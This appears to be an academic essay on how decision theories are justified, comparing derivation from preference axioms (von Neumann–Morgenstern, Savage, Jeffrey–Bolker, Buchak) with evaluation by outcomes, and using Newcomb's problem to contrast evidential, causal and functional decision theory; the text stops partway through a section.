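# How to justify a decision theory: derivation from first principles and evaluation by consequences

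## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and two ways to justify a theory

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, meaning what a person ought to do given what she believes and wants. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who study it start from the rule that one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Theorists disagree about how to calculate that average when a choice is evidence about facts it does not cause. This disagreement has produced rival decision theories and raised the question of what could justify adopting one over another.

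One tradition justifies a decision theory by deriving it from axioms, which are conditions that every rational person's preferences supposedly meet, and proving that anyone whose preferences meet them follows the theory. Another tradition considers a theory justified if the people who use it do better than the people who use its rivals.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision problem has three parts. The acts are the options open to the agent, as decision theorists call whoever is choosing. The states are the ways the world might be, so far as that lies outside the agent's control. An outcome is what results from one act in one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of someone planning a long walk who wonders whether to carry an umbrella:

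| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how much the walker values each outcome. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

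Most theorists now read the probabilities as the agent's own degrees of belief and the utilities as a measure of her preferences, which need not be selfish. The utilities must show more than the order of her preferences, because the relative sizes of the gaps between them can change which act is best. If the utilities were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker would still rank the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella would now have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The zero point and the size of the unit don't matter, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the ranking of acts. Many theorists get these numbers from a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising some expected utility.

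Taking an umbrella neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it, so the same probability of rain applies to both rows of the table. In other choices, the probabilities depend on what the agent does. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that not studying is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She wrongly treats passing as a settled state, when studying makes it more likely. Suppose her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of −8. If she doesn't, the utilities are 5 and −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

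The right probabilities, then, are probabilities given the act. Everybody accepts this, but they disagree about what "given the act" means. To assess an act, the agent supposes that she performs it and asks what follows. She can treat the act as news and revise her beliefs as if she had just learned of it, or she can treat it as an intervention and revise only her beliefs about what the act would bring about. For the student, both ways give the same probabilities.

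### Newcomb's problem

They lead to different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time earlier, a predictor that is right 99% of the time about such choices predicted what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is inside, and she knows all of this.

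| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that she cares only about the money and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her.

**Evidential decision theory** (EDT) directs the agent to the act whose performance would be the best news. It weights each state by its probability conditional on the act:

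EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the states, and U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in S. If the agent learned that she was going to one-box, she would be 99% confident that the million was there. The expected utility of one-boxing is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. For two-boxing it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same example but gives the first figure as $999,000. This is evidently a slip, since the paper later gives $990,000 for the same sum.

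EDT favours one-boxing even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q. Two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. The two are equal when q is 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. If accuracy can differ between the two choices, EDT favours one-boxing when choosing one box raises the agent's confidence that the $1,000,000 is there by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

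"Right 99% of the time" is ambiguous, as Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 and Schmidtz and Wright (2008) mention in a footnote to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. It could mean that the predictor foresaw 99% of one-boxers as one-boxers, or that 99% of those it foresaw as one-boxers took one box. EDT needs the first, which the second doesn't guarantee. Suppose the predictor marks 100 of 10,000 players as one-boxers and 9,900 as two-boxers, and 99% of each group do as foreseen. Then 99 players from each group take one box, so a one-boxer has only an even chance of finding the million. EDT still favours one-boxing, but the expected payoffs are about $500,000 for one-boxing and $1,100 for two-boxing, instead of $990,000 and $11,000. The calculations below use the first reading, and assume that the predictor correctly foresaw 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

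**Causal decision theory** (CDT) directs the agent to the act that she expects to bring about the best results. It holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect. In the version that David Lewis gave in 1981, the sum runs over states K that the act has no influence on, and each state keeps its unconditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

This resembles the student's mistake but avoids it, because the states have to include how results depend on acts. For the student, suitable states would be "I pass either way" (say 0.2), "I pass only if I study" (0.7) and "I fail either way" (0.1). Studying doesn't affect which of these is true, and summing over them gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before.

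In Newcomb's problem the contents of the opaque box are such a state. Let p be the agent's current probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If she foresees this, she will put p at about 0.01, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. An evidential decision theorist would also value two-boxing at $11,000, but would value one-boxing at $990,000.

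The result of this calculation depends on the restriction on states. If the agent instead divided the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with unconditional probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same formula would give $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. CDT forbids that division because the prediction has already been made, so her choice affects whether it is right. CDT therefore needs a prior account of what causes what. EDT does not need one, but it does require the agent to give each act she is considering a probability above zero, because conditional probability is a ratio with P(A) as the denominator. Some critics think that an agent should not assign probabilities to her own acts while choosing between them.

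**Functional decision theory** (FDT) is the newest of the three. Its starting point is that a good predictor must have worked from something, a model of the agent or a simulation, that reaches conclusions in the way the agent does. Two sound calculators on opposite sides of the world will both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent's choice and the prediction are related in this way. Both depend on the output of one mathematical function, the one that takes her beliefs and observations and returns a decision. FDT directs her to choose as if she were setting that output wherever the function runs or someone predicts it:

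EU(a) = E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E stands for expectation and V for the utility received. P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed, and G is a map of what depends on what. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a value, recalculates everything downstream on the map, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT fits the same notation with "do(ACT = a)", where the agent intervenes on her physical act and not on the function that produces it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes the theories similarly: EDT conditions on the act, CDT intervenes on the act, and FDT intervenes on the decision rule.

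Under FDT, the agent supposes that her decision function returns a particular output, and the prediction changes along with her act. Her expected payoff is $990,000 if the output is "one box" and $11,000 if it is "two boxes", so she takes one box.

EDT gives the same numbers, but the two theories calculate them differently and sometimes disagree. Suppose that a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself did no harm. Taking up smoking would still be evidence of having the lesion, so the simple form of EDT advises against it. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so FDT, like CDT, treats the chance of cancer as fixed and permits her to smoke. However, FDT needs the map G, which puts it at a disadvantage to CDT. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a comparable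 method for the wider kind of dependence that FDT uses. They call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

The three theories agree in everyday problems such as the umbrella problem. They can disagree only when something correlates with the agent's act but is not caused by it.

The order in which these ideas appeared explains much of how people argue for them. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for choices among gambles with known chances. In 1954 Leonard Savage replaced the known chances with the agent's degrees of belief and assigned each state a single probability. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey let the probability of a state vary with the act, which produced EDT. Nozick's 1969 paper presented a conflict between Jeffrey's rule and dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is better in every relevant state. Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal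 revision in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978, and Brian Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981) published their own versions. Yudkowsky and Soares named FDT in 2017 and acknowledged earlier writers with similar ideas.

### What could justify a decision theory

Some theorists think that maximising expected utility, in any of these senses, has no deeper justification, because it is simply what pursuing one's ends well consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two sources of support for the policy: representation theorems, which derive it from principles, and arguments that evaluate it by its results and conclude that it does well in the long run.

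A derivation is only as good as its axioms. Anyone who accepts them all must accept the conclusion, so a critic has to find an axiom that a reasonable person could violate. The conclusion may also be too weak to decide between rival theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a theorem James Joyce proved in 1999 yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same theorem for functional decision theory. The theorem therefore supports what the three theories have in common but doesn't settle Newcomb's problem.

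Evaluation by results promises to be less permissive, since the theories leave their followers with different sums of money. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues for putting results first. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who gives a drug to patients and sees whether they recover rather than deducing from first principles that it must work. The decision theorist's trials are thought experiments in which she specifies a problem and who faces it, then deduces how they fare on average. She then infers general principles from whatever succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly, measuring success by the utility that an agent can expect on average over repeated encounters with a problem.

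A trial of decision theories needs a design, and Greene points out that Newcomb's problem allows two. An experimenter can vary the act while holding the contents of the boxes constant, in which case every subject who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than she would otherwise have had. Or the experimenter can vary the decision theory that subjects follow and let the predictor respond to the difference. In that case, followers of a one-boxing theory mostly leave with $1,000,000, and followers of a two-boxing theory mostly leave with $1,000. Both designs measure results, so someone who says that one theory "does better" has already chosen between them, and that choice needs its own justification.

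The choice of problems also needs a justification. A mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to everyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem would make two-boxers rich, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory beats all others in every such set-up. They limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, but they have not managed to define fairness formally.

Much of the literature relies on judgements about cases rather than on either kind of argument. Many philosophers find it absurd to give up smoking because of the imaginary lesion, and they count this against EDT without first agreeing on any axiom or adding up anyone's winnings. Such judgements work like data that a theory ought to fit, but they are least reliable in the cases where we most need them to decide between theories. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose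 two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### The rational act and the procedure it pays to have

Newcomb's problem raises two questions that are easy to confuse: which act is rational for an agent standing in front of the boxes, and which way of making decisions most benefits an agent. A causal decision theorist can consistently answer "two-boxing" to the first and "one that leads to one-boxing" to the second.

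Suppose that on the day before the prediction someone offers the agent a treatment that will turn her into a dependable one-boxer. It would give her a new disposition, a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, which exists before the choice and which a predictor can detect. Because the treatment causes the prediction to change, its benefit counts in full under CDT. She can expect $990,000 with the treatment and $11,000 without it, as a confirmed two-boxer, so under CDT she should pay anything up to $979,000 for it. If nobody offers her the treatment, then under CDT she should take both boxes when she reaches them, because she can no longer affect the prediction. The two verdicts concern different choices at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position as holding that cultivating a disposition to one-box may be rational even though one-boxing is not.

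Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to act as though one had done so. They also argue that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it as soon as they can. Under FDT, both questions have the same answer, because the agent evaluates her act by asking what would follow if her decision procedure produced it.

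The word "procedure" can also mislead because expected utility theory, according to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, is a standard for assessing what people's methods of deliberation produce, not itself such a method. The walker who takes her umbrella out of habit has chosen correctly by that standard without calculating anything. So even a proof that some habit of thought makes people rich would not by itself establish which acts are rational. David Gauthier, whose 1986 criterion Greene quotes, called a disposition rational if and only if its holder can expect to do at least as well by it as by any alternative. That criterion favours the disposition to one-box. Concluding that one-boxing itself is rational requires the further premise that an act inherits the rationality of the disposition behind it, which causal decision theorists reject.

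## Deriving expected utility from axioms about preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known chances. Utility does not appear in any of the axioms, yet anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks lotteries by expected utility.

### The four axioms

Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios, but harder when the goods differ in kind. The Stanford entry *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that a rational person may have no view on this. Most decision theorists therefore require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms.

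Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A car buyer might violate this by comparing the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the third with the first on looks, and so prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what we compare it with. Circular preferences can also lead to a sure loss, but that argument appeals to consequences and is covered later.

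Continuity says that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. People accept a small risk of death for $10 when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and this includes critics who object to the axiom because they think no chance of winning $10 would compensate for any risk of death. But the axiom fails for someone who gives an outcome infinite value, as Pascal did with eternal life.

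Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. If a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, she should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Tails gives her Amsterdam in both cases, so the tosses differ only on heads, where she prefers Cardiff. The axiom extends this to any third prize and any probability of heads above zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assume that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall chances.

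### Reading utilities off preferences

Suppose the traveller also prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

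This method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is what we are trying to justify. The axioms make that assumption unnecessary. For example, she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability 0.75 and Amsterdam otherwise. By independence, if we replace Bangkok with that lottery in a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff, she will like the new gamble just as much as the original. The new gamble gives her Cardiff with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, and Amsterdam otherwise. This probability equals the expected utility of the original coin toss.

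The same replacement works for every lottery. Continuity guarantees that each prize has an equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and independence lets her replace the prize with that lottery. Each lottery then reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome. The axioms imply that she prefers a higher chance of it to a lower one, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Because the axioms together imply expected utility, a critic of expected utility for lotteries has to reject at least one of them.

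The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4. The utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may have identical preferences over every lottery even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

### Savage's derivation of probabilities

Few real choices come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far they apply to that day. Savage showed how to derive both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

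Savage treated an act as an assignment of outcomes to states. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, for example, gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. Suppose someone can choose between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers to bet on heads, and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, she presumably considers heads more likely. Savage defined "more likely" by this preference. He added an axiom that the size of the prize must not affect which event she prefers to bet on.

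To get from comparisons to numbers, Savage needed events of arbitrarily small probability, such as particular outcomes of a long run of coin tosses. If someone thinks a coin is fair, and would rather bet on rain than on two heads in a row but would rather bet on a single head than on rain, her probability of rain is between 1/4 and 1/2. Bets on longer runs of tosses narrow the range. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities fits preferences that satisfy his axioms. He could then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to obtain the utilities.

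Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event doesn't happen, the agent's preference between them must depend only on their outcomes when it does. This allows an act's value to be a sum of separate contributions from each state. The principle also makes her beliefs behave like probabilities. If she considers E more likely than F, and G is incompatible with both, she must consider "E or G" more likely than "F or G".

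However, the principle is reasonable only if the acts don't alter the probabilities of the states, which rules out states such as the student's passing her exam. The Stanford entry *Decision Theory* points out that this makes the derivation circular. To choose suitable states, the theorist must already know which states the agent believes are independent of her acts, but the theory was supposed to derive the agent's beliefs.

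Another difficulty is that Savage's theorem requires preferences about impossible acts. He required an outcome to be equally desirable in every state, so its description has to include everything the agent cares about. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome must be "lemonade in hot weather". But the agent must also have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. It's hard to see why a rational person should have preferences about that.

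### Small worlds

A complete description would cover the agent's whole life. Savage recognised that nobody can plan on this scale, so he restricted his theory to "small worlds", simplified decision problems that ignore most distinctions between states. In the omelette problem, for example, a ruined omelette counts as a final outcome, though how bad it is depends on what else there is to eat and what the cook does next. Savage could not give general principles for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgement and experience.

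This restriction weakens the derivation, because the axioms can't show that the agent has framed her problem well. If rationality requires a decision about the frame, that decision seems to need its own frame, and so on. The Stanford entry answers that a choice can still be rational if the agent has good reason to believe that no other framing would have led her to a better choice by her own standards. That seems fair, but it relies on a judgement that the axioms don't supply.

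### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people break independence. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rivals to expected utility has prizes of $1 million and $5 million. We can present it as a draw from 100 tickets:

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
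| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, since A guarantees $1 million. Most also prefer D to C, since they will probably win nothing either way and $5 million is much more than $1 million. But on the last 89 tickets, A gives the same prize as B, and C the same prize as D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

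No choice of utilities fits both preferences. On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, let x be the utility of $5 million. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be less than 1.1, but preferring D to C requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be more than 1.1.

Defenders of expected utility say that the common preferences are irrational. Independence seems compelling when stated in general terms, and the table makes it easy to see that the last column is irrelevant to either choice. On this view, people who see the table should revise one of their preferences, as they would correct an error in arithmetic.

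Others defend the preferences without giving up expected utility, by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million would bring regret, so the $0 in B is a worse outcome than the $0 in D, and the two choices no longer conflict. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this approach with a case from the economist Mark Machina. A mother can give a treat to her daughter or her son, and she prefers to toss a coin because that is fairer. If the outcomes specify only which child gets the treat, no utilities can make the coin toss better than both giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son. Calling her irrational would be absurd, and the obvious remedy is to include fairness in the outcomes.

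But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever they like, nobody can violate the axioms. Broome would allow a distinction between two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would allow it whenever the agent actually prefers one. Under Broome's rule, people can still violate the axioms, but applying the rule requires a view about which preferences are reasonable, and the axioms were supposed to be neutral about that.

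### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Lara Buchak thinks independence is too strong. Suppose two people prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but she cares a lot about being sure of at least one. Expected utility theory can represent these preferences only by treating the second cup as worth less than the first to both people, but the second person values the cups equally.

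A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin shows a related difficulty. Suppose that someone would reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The theory can explain her mild caution about the small bet only by assuming that extra money is worth less and less to her, and this assumption implies absurd caution about large bets.

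Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, published in 2013, adds a function r that expresses how much the agent cares about the better possibilities. With outcomes numbered from worst to best, an act is worth

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where the sum starts at the second-worst outcome and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which she is sure to get at least. She then adds each improvement on it, weighted by r of her chance of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability.

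With r(p) = p² and a utility of 2 for $5 million, the Allais preferences fit. A is worth 1. B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than A. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, less than D, which is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The second coffee drinker's preference also fits, since the coin toss is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 to her and one certain cup is worth 1.

This theory also has a representation theorem. Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions and derives unique probabilities, a unique r, and utilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Having a theorem therefore doesn't favour expected utility over its rival, and the dispute is about whether rationality requires the sure-thing principle. Critics argue that Buchak's theory can lead people to refuse free information or to abandon their own plans partway through. These objections concern how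 the theory performs over several choices, so they don't rely only on the intuitive appeal of independence.

### From the theorem to the norm

If all the axioms are requirements of rationality, we can describe a rational agent's preferences as maximising some expected utility. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) argues that it doesn't follow that she maximises her own expected utility, because the probabilities and utilities in that description may not match her actual degrees of belief and strengths of desire.

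They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, is hit on the head and acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires, but keeps his own preferences between acts. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but still chooses whatever will keep her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

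The gap also affects what people ought to do. Suppose Jones has a glass of fine whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility, he still satisfies the axioms.

The argument needs a further premise to close the gap, namely that if an agent's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, the probabilities and utilities the theorem assigns her are her actual degrees of belief and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise Representation Accuracy, following David Christensen, and argue that it is either unjustified or useless.

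As a claim about psychology, the premise is about people who never violate the axioms, and no such people are known. In experiments, subjects regularly make the Allais choices and violate transitivity. We therefore have no evidence about how people who never violate the axioms would think, and they might choose by some rule other than expected utility.

If the premise is a definition, it can't be false, but then no one can violate the norm of maximising expected utility. Anyone who has beliefs and utilities in the defined sense automatically maximises expected utility, and the norm doesn't apply to someone who violates the axioms, because she has no such beliefs or utilities to act on.

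Many decision theorists do define utility by preference, and they can reply that "maximise expected utility" has two readings, which Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* distinguishes. It can mean "maximise the expectation of the utilities you have" or "have preferences that maximise the expectation of some utility function". The theorem supports the second reading, and people who make the Allais choices violate the requirement in this sense, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, makes the point in terms of behaviour, saying that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility.

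Meacham and Weisberg answer that this makes the theorem redundant, because "choose as if you maximised expected utility" only repeats the premise that preferences should satisfy the axioms. This seems right as a point about justification, but the theorem still lets the traveller who accepts the axioms work out how she should rank complicated lotteries from a few simple comparisons.

Buchak also explains how someone could have utilities derived from preferences and still fail to maximise them. Suppose a man carries an umbrella whenever the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day leaves it at home when he thinks rain is almost certain. We would interpret him using the nearest coherent set of preferences, and conclude that he minds getting wet much more than carrying an umbrella and made a mistake that day. On this account, an occasional lapse can violate the norm. The account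 works less well for the Allais choices, which many people make deliberately and continue to defend.

### Other ways to represent the same preferences

Meacham and Weisberg's case is stronger because different descriptions of an agent can fit the same preferences. Savage's theorem yields only one set of probabilities if we assume that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that the agent maximises expected utility. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that someone whose degrees of belief break those laws, and who follows a different rule, can have the same preferences.

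Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that produces such beliefs. It replaces each probability p below 1 with b = 1/(1 − p) − 2 and makes certainty infinite. An impossible event then gets −1, and heads and tails on a fair coin get 0 each, although "heads or tails" gets infinity. These numbers violate every axiom of probability, but they rank events in the same order as before. If an agent with these beliefs weights each outcome's utility by 1 − 1/(b + 2), she is weighting it by the original p. She therefore makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser, and no one could tell from her preferences which of the two she is.

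Christensen tried to rule out such cases with another norm. He proposed that if an agent is more confident of one event than of another, she ought to prefer having a desirable prize depend on the first. This norm makes no claim about psychology, and Holmes violates it after his injury. But the strange beliefs in the formula satisfy it, because it concerns only how an agent ranks events by confidence. The norm therefore can't show that her beliefs should obey the laws of probability.

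Zynda's own solution is to deny that the two agents differ. In his view, the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the representations share, such as that she considers rain more likely than snow. The exact numbers are a choice of notation, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This leaves rules about comparative confidence, for example that whatever is certain is at least as likely as anything else.

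Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. If only the order is real, nobody can consider one thing *much* more likely than another. But such differences explain behaviour. A person answers at once when asked whether to bet on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but takes longer when asked whether to bet on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien. We could combine Zynda's view with Christensen's norm to get a valid argument for the comparative rules. However, those rules are more plausible than the preference axioms it would derive them from, so the argument would persuade few people who didn't already accept the rules.

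Meacham and Weisberg suggest defending expected utility the way people defend ethical principles, by weighing its advantages and comparing it with considered judgements about cases. The norm would then no longer be based on the theorems, though someone could still argue for each axiom in the same way.

### Axioms about the value of acts

The gap between representation and reality arises because these theorems derive beliefs and utilities from preferences between acts. In *From Outcomes to Acts* (2004), the philosopher Martin Peterson instead takes the probabilities of states and the utilities of outcomes as given and asks what value an act should have based on them.

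His axioms are roughly as follows. If every outcome of an act has the same utility, the act has that utility too. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, the first act has a higher value. We can divide states into equally probable parts without changing the value of any act. And if we make the better of two equally probable outcomes slightly worse, some improvement in the other will compensate for it.

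The umbrella example shows how such axioms can lead to expected utility. If the walker leaves her umbrella at home, she has a 0.6 chance of a utility of 0 and a 0.4 chance of a utility of 10. We can divide these chances into five equally probable states, with utilities of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If a unit gained in one state makes up for a unit lost in another, we can move utility from the better states to the worse ones until every state has 4, without changing the act's value. The act is therefore worth 4, which is its expected utility.

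Jones is no longer a counterexample, because the utilities are his own from the start and so the principle tells him to drink the whisky. Peterson also does not assume independence or the sure-thing principle. But he needs utilities that measure strength of desire and don't come from preferences between gambles. He can't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, because their method already builds expected utility into the scale.

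The walker's calculation also depends on trading utility one for one between equally probable states. Someone who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² would reject that rate. For a coin toss between a bad outcome and a good one, she gives the bad outcome three times the weight of the good one, so making the bad outcome a third of a unit better would compensate her for making the good one a full unit worse. To argue that she is mistaken, a defender of expected utility has to show that equally probable outcomes should get equal weight, which people who make the Allais choices dispute.

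## Axioms for evidential and for causal expected utility

Savage's theorem gives an agent probabilities for the states, but it doesn't specify which states she should use. In Newcomb's problem, the choice of states determines whether she takes one box or two.

### Savage's theory and the choice of states

Savage's axioms are plausible only if the states are independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem we could divide the possibilities by whether the opaque box is full or empty, or by whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent is undecided, so she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. Savage's formula weights each payoff by the unconditional probability of its state:

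| States | Is her act evidence about the state? | Can her act affect the state? | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box full (0.5) or empty (0.5) | yes | no | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Prediction right (0.99) or wrong (0.01) | no | yes | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Her act determines whether the prediction is right, so CDT forbids the second division. But her act is no evidence about whether it is right, because she is 99% confident that it is right whichever option she takes.

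The Stanford entry *Decision Theory* states Savage's requirement as probabilistic independence of states from acts, and only the division into "right or wrong" meets it. A causal decision theorist wants causal independence instead, which requires the division into "full or empty". Savage's axioms don't determine which kind of independence to require. In his theory, an act is only an assignment of outcomes to states and has no probability of its own, so the theory can't express that an act is evidence for a state or causes one.

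Some restriction on states is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal decision theory, Lewis observed that if each state fixes how good the result is, every act has the same expected utility. If the agent's states were "I leave with nothing", "I leave with $1,000" and so on, each state would contribute the same amount to both acts, and she would be indifferent between them.

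In 1984 Gibbard adapted Savage's theorem to CDT by adding two conditions: the agent must be certain that the states would be the same whatever she did, and certain which of the things she cares about would result from each act in each state. Under these conditions Savage's formula gives the same values as CDT. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, accepts conditions on belief but doesn't want to build on Savage's theorem, which needs preferences about impossible acts and handles small worlds badly. Gibbard's version also can't help to settle Newcomb's problem, because it assumes causal independence as a premise, and an evidentialist could just as easily require that acts carry no evidence about the states.

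### The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Jeffrey avoided having to choose states by treating acts, states and outcomes as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true, so "I take one box" appears in the same ranking as "it rains tomorrow". An act differs from other propositions only in that she can make it true. Oddly, she therefore assesses her own options much as an onlooker would.

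The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. He assumed that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, for example by how a coin lands. He also needed two axioms that don't appear in Savage's theory or in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

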